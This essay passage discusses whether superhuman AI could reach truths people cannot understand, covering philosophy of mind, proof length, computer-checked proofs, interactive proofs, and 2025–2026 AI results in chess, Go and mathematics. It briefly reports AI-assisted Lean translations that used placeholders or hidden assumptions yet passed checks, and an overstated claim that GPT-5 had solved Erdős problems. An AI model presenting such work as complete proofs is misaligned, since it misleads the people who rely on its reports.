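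Recognising a pattern in every case is also different from understanding it. A person can't check in their head whether a string of a million nested brackets balances, but they can understand what balancing means, because one short rule covers infinitely many strings.

Yampolskiy next argues that people could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have more. If you tried to represent every state of a larger mind with a different state of your own, you would run out, just as thirteen people can't all have birthdays in different months.

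This would be right if understanding something meant holding a complete copy of it, but people can understand things without one. A mileage counter with six wheels has a million states, yet a child can understand it after watching a few wheels turn, because whenever one goes from 9 to 0, the wheel to its left moves on by one. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, far too many for anyone to track, but a schoolchild can learn why squeezing the air raises its pressure. Yampolskiy could reply that the schoolchild doesn't understand the air completely, but by that standard people already fail to understand ordinary objects such as balloons.

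His argument about compression is better. He treats an explanation as a shorter description that keeps everything relevant to the decision, and some descriptions can't be shortened. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so the three-bit strings can't all have shorter substitutes. Of the strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500 can have a substitute at least ten bits shorter. If a machine's decision were like most strings, its only accurate explanation would be as long as a full description of the machine's workings.

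But machines learn by finding patterns, so we have no reason to expect their decisions to resemble random strings. A decision that depended on a billion factors with no pattern would have no explanation for any mind to understand. Yampolskiy himself says that another AI would face the same problem. On this argument, then, a machine's only advantage over people is that it could store the billion factors.

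An intermediate possibility is harder to dismiss. A machine's reasons might be reducible from a billion factors to forty but no further, with all forty mattering together. That would be a real explanation, but a person could only work through it in pieces, while a machine could consider it as a whole. Yampolskiy's counting arguments don't show that such cases exist, but Halford's experiment gives us some reason to worry about them.

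Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's theorem. He matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and points out that some true statements have no proof. But Gödel's theorem is about what follows from a given set of axioms, so a superintelligence that used the same axioms couldn't prove those statements either. He admits that the matching doesn't preserve what the decisions are about. His suggestion that people can't grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250 is weaker still, because IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how difficult an idea is. On the usual scale, fewer than one person in 10²² would score that high.

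### Whether an untranslatable way of thinking makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we can make sense of the idea of a completely alien way of thinking. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked how we could know that a creature was speaking a language if we couldn't translate any of it. To tell its speech from noise, we would have to connect the sounds with what it believed and what was happening around it, and that is how translation begins. Any evidence that we could never translate the sounds would also be evidence that they weren't a language.

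Davidson then considered languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose you are watching a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. If your friend has good eyesight, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you assume that he sees the same boat and agrees with you about most other things. Davidson thought we could identify differences between two ways of thinking only against a background of this kind of agreement.

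Davidson also considered a chain of languages. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, though we couldn't. He objected that we would know the Saturnians could do this only from what they told us, and we would begin to wonder whether we had translated them correctly. We would be in a similar position if a machine told us in plain English that it had thoughts no English sentence could express.

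However, the machine could offer better evidence than its word. If it cured diseases that no doctor could treat, and the cures kept working after it gave up explaining them, we would have good reason to think it knew something we didn't. The incomprehension claim also doesn't require a mind whose thoughts we can't translate at all. We might agree with it about boats, chess and most of physics, which would give us all the shared background Davidson wanted. We could still fail to follow it on a few subjects.

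In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can't understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem, although other people can translate everything they say. Nagel imagines a world in which everyone is like this. General relativity would still be true there, but nobody could conceive of it. If one inhabitant suggested that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right, and anyone who told him that this made no sense would be wrong. Nagel then asks us to imagine beings who are to us as we are to these people. They could truthfully say that some facts are beyond us, and those facts would be the same even if no such beings existed.

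This convincingly answers anyone who thinks the incomprehension claim is nonsense, but it doesn't show that the claim is true of us. Nagel also assumes that the people he imagines could never learn relativity, however much time they had and however good their teachers were. If they could learn it in ten thousand years with enough paper, they would differ from us in speed rather than in kind. Deutsch disagrees with people like Nagel largely about that assumption, and nobody can test it.

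The AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that different minds should end up with many of the same ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he pointed out that all problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials, so each needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every developing intelligence will come across them.

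His evidence was an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow ran thousands of the simplest possible Turing machines. Some stopped at once, many erased their tapes and most got stuck repeating themselves. The few that did anything interesting all counted, repeatedly making a row of symbols longer by one, although nobody had designed them to do so.

Arithmetic also has no close alternatives. Suppose some aliens have our arithmetic, except that for them 2 + 2 = 5. Since 2 + 2 is also 4, it follows that 4 = 5, and subtracting 4 from each side gives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number then shows that the number equals 0. Their system would be useless for keeping track of food or anything else, so they would have to abandon it or change many other rules.

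Minsky gives us good reason to expect some common ground with almost any mind that has to solve problems in our universe. This would help with Davidson's problem, since people could start translating from arithmetic and physical objects. But the experiment covered only the simplest machines, and machines with more rules can behave in far more varied ways. Minsky applied the argument only to minds still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world, and he accepted that we might not be able to sympathise with what more advanced minds cared about. So two minds could both know how to count but have nothing in common in their most advanced ideas.

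### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel distinguish between familiar and strange minds. They reject the single scale used in much of this debate, which ranks dogs below us and superior minds above. A mind is familiar to the extent that it thinks as we do. It can seem familiar because it gives the answers we would, yet reach them in an unfamiliar way. An octopus is stranger than a dog, but it still has to find food and a mate, as we do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

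One of their examples is image-recognition software. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet the software confidently misidentifies it. Critics took such mistakes as proof that the software had understood nothing. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues tested a different explanation. They altered pictures so that a program mistook them for something else, such as a dog for a cat, and labelled each one with the program's wrong answer. Then they trained a new program on these pictures alone. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, but the new program identified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

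The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like. People can't see these patterns, but researchers can measure them and study them with a computer, so this may be no more a difference in kind than our inability to see ultraviolet light. It would be a difference in kind if nobody could ever understand what the patterns had to do with being a cat.

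The software in this example is not superior to us, because a person wouldn't make its mistakes. Two minds could each understand something the other never would, and then neither would be superior. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to stay uneven and think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from us. If they're right, a superintelligence that beats us at nearly everything is less likely. But a machine that failed at simple tasks could still have an idea that no human could follow.

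## Truths too long to follow, and how they can be checked

An explanation can be too long for anyone to follow even if every step is easy. Suppose each step of a proof is as simple as "all whales are mammals, and this is a whale, so this is a mammal". A reader who checked one step a second for sixteen hours a day would get through about 1.7 billion steps in eighty years, so nobody could read all of a trillion-step proof. Six hundred people could read it between them in a lifetime, but none of them would have followed the whole proof.

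### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to measure how far a text can be shortened. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print "01" half a million times, so that text has low complexity. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few lines can calculate them, so their complexity is low too. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, meaning that no program much shorter than the list can print it.

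No program can calculate the complexity of every text. If one could, a fairly short program could use it to go through all possible texts in order and print the first whose complexity is above 10¹⁰⁰. But no program that short can print a text that complex, so this is a contradiction. People who have only a long description of something therefore can't always find out whether a short one exists, and neither could a superior mind that ran on a computer.

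A proof can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be hard to follow. A short program can write out every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves a given theorem. So if a theorem is short to state, its shortest proof has low Kolmogorov complexity, even if it has more steps than the universe has atoms. Proof length therefore needs its own theory, which Kurt Gödel began.

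### Gödel's speed-up

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. A stronger system can also reason about sets of whole numbers, and a still stronger one about sets of those sets. In 1936 Gödel announced that each system has much shorter proofs of some theorems than the system below it. Buss (2021) states in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that no computable function limits the difference. For any rule a computer can calculate, such as raising 10 to the power of a proof's length, there is a theorem whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the rule gives for its proof in the stronger system.

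Gödel measured the length of a proof by its number of steps, and he never published a proof of his claim. Other logicians later proved versions that counted symbols, and Buss gave the first publicly known proof of the original claim in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

The following sentence shows how such a difference can arise: "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also confirm that the proof existed, and would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it, but that proof is at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long. A system with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can use the short argument above instead.

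The philosopher George Boolos found an example that doesn't refer to itself. He defined a function *f* that grows extremely fast. Here *f*(1, *x*) doubles *x*, *f*(2, *x*) is 2 to the power *x*, and *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, so *f*(3, 4) is 65,536. The value of *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is far larger again. If 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then *f*(5, 5) has it.

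This seems obvious, but it has no short proof in first-order logic, which can't make statements about all properties. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that without lemmas, the shortest first-order proof has roughly *f*(5, 5) steps, too many for anyone to write down in this universe. Lemmas don't help, because the one you need is about properties in general. Second-order logic can express that lemma and has a short proof, which researchers have checked in several computer systems, according to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022). When a person supplies just the definition of an "inductive" property, automatic provers can find the rest of the proof in milliseconds.

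A superior mind might similarly have a concept that reduces an impossibly long argument to a page. A mind without the concept would never reach these theorems in practice, but it could in principle, so they don't show a difference in kind.

But people can learn, unlike formal systems. Gödel and Boolos were human, and they worked in both the weaker and the stronger systems. Anyone who learns Boolos's definition can follow his short proof. If there are concepts that no human could learn, the speed-up theorem implies that some proofs would be far longer without them, but it gives us no reason to think such concepts exist.

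People also have to decide whether to believe a new axiom. Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so someone who adds its consistency as an axiom needs other grounds for believing it. A superior mind might offer us an axiom that made hard proofs short, and we could follow every proof without knowing whether the axiom was true. The shortness of the proofs would be no evidence for the axiom, because a contradictory axiom gives short proofs of everything.

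### The four-colour theorem

In 1852, Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Some mathematicians suspected that this four-colour conjecture was true but that its proof was too long to write down. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, merging it with a neighbour gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. When you put the country back, its neighbours use at most three of them, so one is left over for it. Four colours are then enough for the original map, so a smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if an argument like this rules it out.

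To prove the theorem, Appel and Haken needed a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had such a list: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument for the country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with much larger arrangements, and their final list had 1,482.

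They used 1,200 hours of computer time on three machines. A reader could check by hand, in a couple of months, that every map contains an arrangement from the list. But checking that each arrangement was reducible took too much calculation to do by hand, so the journal's referees wrote and ran their own program. People understood the plan of the proof, why it would work, and what the computer was doing in each case, but they had to trust that it had done all the cases correctly.

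The computer also helped search for a proof. Appel and Haken recall that by 1975 their program was combining the tricks they had given it, often more cleverly than they would have themselves. They later discarded the program and did that part by hand, so its methods hadn't gone beyond what they could understand.

Fifty years later, nobody has found a short proof. In 1997 other mathematicians reduced the list to 633 arrangements. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues prove a stronger result in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), using more than 8,200 arrangements. They point out that no human needs to look at any of these, but they still want people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs.

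### The 200-terabyte proof

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

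After the researchers had removed numbers that couldn't affect whether a valid colouring existed, 3,745 were left, with more than 10¹¹²⁷ possible colourings. Their program ruled out many of these at once. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and that may force the colours of other numbers. When the program reached a contradiction, it could rule out every colouring that began with the same choices. The researchers split the problem into a million cases, which 800 processors finished in about two days. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. CNRS News' *The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (2016) claims it would take a person ten billion years to read, but that allows 26 minutes for each character. At one character a second, it would take about six million years.

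People can follow the end of the argument. If you fix the colour of one number, so that swapping red and blue doesn't count as a new solution, then in every successful colouring up to 7,824 the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and that 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². So 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. But the only known reason those four numbers must have those colours is that the program ruled out everything else.

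Heule and colleagues understood the question, the method and the rules that each step had to obey. They had to trust the computers to apply the rules correctly and make sure that the program was solving the right problem. The code that translated the question into logical formulas was only 19 lines long, so a person could check it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of all million cases, using software that its developers had formally proved correct. The paper still adds the condition that the translation into formulas was right.

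Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, proofs like this are "a giant heap of random information". The heap isn't random in Kolmogorov's sense, since software far smaller than 200 terabytes produced it. The researchers don't know whether a proof that people could read exists. A superior mind might find such a proof and show it to us if there is one. Otherwise, it would also have to go through an enormous number of cases, and its advantage would be speed and storage.

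### Whether a proof nobody can survey is a proof

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what counts as a mathematical proof. According to Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), he thought that traditional proofs are *surveyable*, meaning that a person can look them over and verify them. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof of the theorem, so our confidence in it depends on evidence that the machines worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had begun to rely on experiments, and that we know this theorem partly from experience.

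Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A professor's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense if a student can't follow it, and so is a computer's proof if nobody can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought calculation had always depended partly on experience, even when people did it by hand. Swart (1980) argued that mathematical truths don't depend on experience, no matter how people arrive at them, but also proposed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that we know theorems proved by computer partly from experience, but thought a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's.

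Teller seems right that length alone doesn't stop something from being a proof. Tymoczko was also right that our reasons for believing the theorem include facts about machines. But our reasons for believing long hand proofs include facts about people, who get tired and overlook things. Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years. Appel remembered that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while those under forty couldn't believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

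O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between two kinds of survey is more useful for the incomprehension claim. You survey a proof *locally* if you check each step, and *globally* if you see why steps of that kind are enough to prove the theorem. Mathematicians can survey the four-colour proof globally but not locally, and they understand a good deal about why the theorem is true. Someone who checked every line without seeing the plan would be more like the man in Searle's room. Even a global survey of the Pythagorean triples proof explains little, because the plan is mainly to rule out every possibility.

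### What a proof assistant checks

It usually takes much longer to solve a sudoku than to check the answer. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether the same is true of proofs. He imagined a machine that determines whether a statement has a proof of *n* symbols. If the machine's work grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², he wrote, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. He thought this quite possible. Most computer scientists now doubt it, though nobody has proved it impossible. If they are right, finding proofs will stay much harder than checking them, and people could leave the finding to a superior mind.

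A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Coq, is a program that checks proofs. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It checks every proof the same way, whether the proof comes from a student, a search program or a superintelligence. Designers keep the kernel short so people can inspect it. *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* reports that the kernel of one proof assistant, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines.

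*Formal Proof* (2008) describes how Gonthier put the entire four-colour proof into Coq. Some of the 633 arrangements involve about 20 million cases each. Gonthier wrote a program to test whether an arrangement was reducible and proved in Coq that any arrangement that passed was. Coq could then run the program on each arrangement, so nobody had to write out the cases.

A sceptic no longer has to read the proof, but Gonthier points out that she must still "unravel all the definitions" to check that the theorem means what it should. His first version depended on 5,000 lines of difficult combinatorics. In the final version, she needs to understand only about 40 lines on regions of the plane and 100 on real numbers.

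Such definitions are easy to get wrong. In Lean's standard library, dividing any number by zero gives zero, which is harmless if you know about it. An engineer who didn't could define the load on each support of a bridge as the total weight divided by the number of supports, then ask for a proof that this load never exceeds ten tonnes. Lean would accept a proof that a bridge with no supports meets the limit, because the load comes out as zero.

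Users also have to check what a proof assumes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to translate an AI system's recent proof into Lean. One filled gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. The other was complete only because it assumed two of the deepest results it needed. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the files could have mistaken both for full proofs.

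### Checking a claim by asking questions

A proof assistant needs a complete proof, which may be too long for any computer to store. An *interactive proof* avoids this problem by letting the person checking a claim ask unpredictable questions.

The classic example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if renaming the dots of one gives the other. A ring of six dots is different from two separate triangles, although every dot has two lines in both. With 1,000 dots, there are more than 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to rename them, and a difference can be very hard to find.

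Suppose a powerful machine, the prover, claims that two graphs are different. A person, the verifier, can test the claim with a procedure that Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised in the 1980s:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph she chose.
4. They repeat this with a new toss each time.

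If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, so a sufficiently powerful prover will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent prover can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For 30 times in a row, it is about one in a billion.

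In 1990 Adi Shamir showed how much this kind of questioning can achieve by proving that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a verifier of any correct "yes" answer, but almost never of a wrong one, while the verifier's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

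One example is whether a player can force a win in a board game within 100 turns. With 30 choices at each turn, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ lines of play. A computer could go through them one at a time without using much memory, but it would never finish. A prover that knew the answer could convince a verifier by answering a manageable number of questions.

For example, suppose the prover claims to know the total of a formula over all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of 100 switches. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* that gives the total over the other 99 switches when the first is set to *x*. She checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then she chooses a random number *r*, often far larger than 1, and asks the prover to justify the formula's value at *r*. That leaves 99 switches. After 100 rounds none are left, and she can calculate the last value herself.

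If the original total was false, the prover had to send a false formula to pass the first check. Suppose all the formulas are quadratic. A false one can agree with the true one for at most two values of *x*, so it is almost certainly wrong at *r*, and the prover has to send another false formula in the next round. If the verifier picks each *r* at random from a trillion numbers, the chance that the false total goes undetected is at most one in five billion. Shamir found a way to turn questions about games, and every other problem in PSPACE, into calculations of this kind.

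For claims like these, people can tell when an unexplained answer is wrong, even if the prover is far more intelligent than they are and wants to deceive them. This is an exception to Yampolskiy's warning that people who accept answers without explanations can't tell when the answers become wrong. But they may gain no insight. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can be confident that the graphs are different and use that fact, but she might not be able to name a single difference.

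The theorem also assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real machine has, and it covers only claims that someone can state precisely. The claim that a new drug is safe isn't one of these, because it depends on how patients' bodies react. A machine could prove to a doctor that a mathematical model predicts no harm, but she would still need trials to find out whether the model was right.

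## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

Chess programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s and Go programs since 2016. In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody has met a superintelligence, but these machines let us test both claims on real cases. A machine that does far better than any person is evidence against the ceiling claim. It is also evidence against the incomprehension claim, at least for machines of that kind, if people can then acquire the knowledge behind its performance.

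### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether it had learned things about chess that no human knew, and whether they could teach these things to people.

AlphaZero's neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and its search explores where those moves lead. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a concept behind each plan by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and finding weights on these numbers that scored the chosen line higher. Suppose the network used only three numbers, and the chosen line led to (4, 2, 7) while a rejected one led to (4, 5, 1). Putting all the weight on the third number scores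 the chosen line 7 and the rejected one 1. Other weights would also work, so the researchers favoured those that used as few numbers as possible.

The researchers kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and helped another AI program that didn't already know it. Then they made puzzles from these concepts and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row so that it can regroup on the other side of the board. Most players would instead continue their attack by capturing with a rook. After studying examples like this, all four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond ours but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

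Four players are a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The researchers compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice at this kind of puzzle may explain some of the gain.

The conclusion is also too broad, because the method was likely to miss the ideas that would be hardest to teach. Grandmasters saw only concepts that corresponded to a simple set of weights and that another program could learn. The study shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, but it doesn't show how much they can learn.

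It is also hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned why AlphaZero chooses its moves or only what kind of move it tends to play. They had to apply each concept after seeing examples, which takes more than memorising a move. But a player can sense that the queen belongs on the other side of the board without being able to calculate why the attack fails. AlphaZero also relies on its search, not only its network.

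Learning from chess programs has not brought people close to their level. The best human players are rated about 2,850, while the best programs are rated above 3,500 on computer rating lists. The two scales don't match exactly, because programs mostly play each other. If they did match, a gap of 650 points would mean that the human would score about two points in a hundred games, mostly from draws.

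### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, because human players had long thought a stone there was too far from the edge of the board. Professionals soon began to study with programs like it.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each player's chance of winning after their own move and after the program's choice. If the player's move left a 52% chance and the program's choice would have left 55%, the player lost three percentage points. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared.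 They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

The researchers say only that the programs may have caused this, since other things also changed over those years. Copying could also explain part of it. A professional who memorised the program's favourite openings would score well when the same kind of program judged her moves, even without knowing what the openings were for. But almost every game of Go soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, so a player who had only memorised moves would lose her advantage after the opening.

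People have learned at least one strategy from a machine well enough to explain it. In 2023, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won by slowly surrounding a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo often fails to defend in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play. A human opponent would probably have noticed the danger. Pelrine was still far weaker than KataGo in ordinary play, but he understood something about the game that was missing from KataGo's play.

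### From finding old papers to proving new theorems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which have become a popular test for AI. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, had listed the ten as open because he didn't know of those solutions.

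In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a flat surface. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs, because each of the ten rows and ten columns contains nine. Other arrangements have more, but in 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements that exceed his limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes.

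The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and explained it in more familiar terms. Park reports that one of them, Timothy Gowers, would have recommended the model's argument to the leading journal in mathematics without hesitation if a human had submitted it. The nine said that experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. The model had found something that people had missed for eighty years, but they could understand it after working on it.

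In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park argues that this kind of work will become more important as machines improve, and that the United States is cutting the funding that trains people to do it. "A proof is a product," he writes. "Understanding is a capacity." One of his examples is a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network learned to treat numbers as rotations. Nine hours is a turn of 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or two o'clock.

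No one had taught the network this method. The researchers recognised it because they already knew the mathematics of rotations and waves. Park infers that people without that training couldn't have understood what the network was doing. He is right that understanding depends on having people with the necessary education. If none were left, nobody would understand a machine's idea, even if it were within human reach in principle. But the example comes from a tiny network, and Park notes that the most advanced systems are vastly larger.

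### A correct proof that taught little

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys them could break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that one of its internal systems had proved that such a breakdown can happen.

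NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on a math problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 1,100 years to read them all. An expert could read the finished proof, which is only 166 pages, in a few days, but understanding it is much harder.

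James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans", because it doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas connect. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. But papers by people can be badly written too, and none of these mathematicians said the ideas were beyond human understanding. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

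They still thought it was correct, because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, the proof assistant, and the code passed its checks. But in October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the paper, so anyone who had struggled through the 166 pages had read an argument that the computer hadn't checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

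Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further progress. He explained that the answer wouldn't transform weather forecasting or other practical work. He hoped people would use AI both to solve the problem and to prepare for the next advances in the field.

Something closer to this happened with the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily to prove that these flows can also break down, even without an outside force. They published a Lean version and a proof that people can read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the Euler result first among three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them.

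Another of the three, a 79-page paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster, claims to prove the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. However, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it when it appeared.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, they cover 372 families of results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public product. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every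 result came from one copy of the model answering a single prompt.

Ten thousand copies working for days might have succeeded on Navier–Stokes by speed and numbers, as Deutsch would expect. If each of the hundreds of solutions took one copy a few hours, they are harder to explain this way, which matters for the ceiling claim. But OpenAI hadn't published the prompts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating the claims about single prompts as unverified until others could use the model and replicate them.

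Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions, but the checking is incomplete. In November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI writes: whether the formal statement matches the real problem, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Buzzard's remark that, for many of the October results, nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions.

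Even if all 722 manuscripts are correct, people can't absorb them as fast as machines produce them. An expert who needed a month to understand each one would take 60 years to understand them all. Three weeks after releasing them, OpenAI announced three more major results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while five physicists decide whether they are convinced, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it is correct or whether they could understand it.

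### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. It gives about 78,628 primes below a million, while there are actually 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the error always stays small, at less than 550 for numbers up to a million. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and based many other results on it, but no one could prove it.

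On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had done so. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional proof. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the code. Torres explains that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it. This rules out a misleading definition that would make the code appear to prove the hypothesis when it doesn't. Several versions of Lean's checker also accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers wrote these versions in different languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug.

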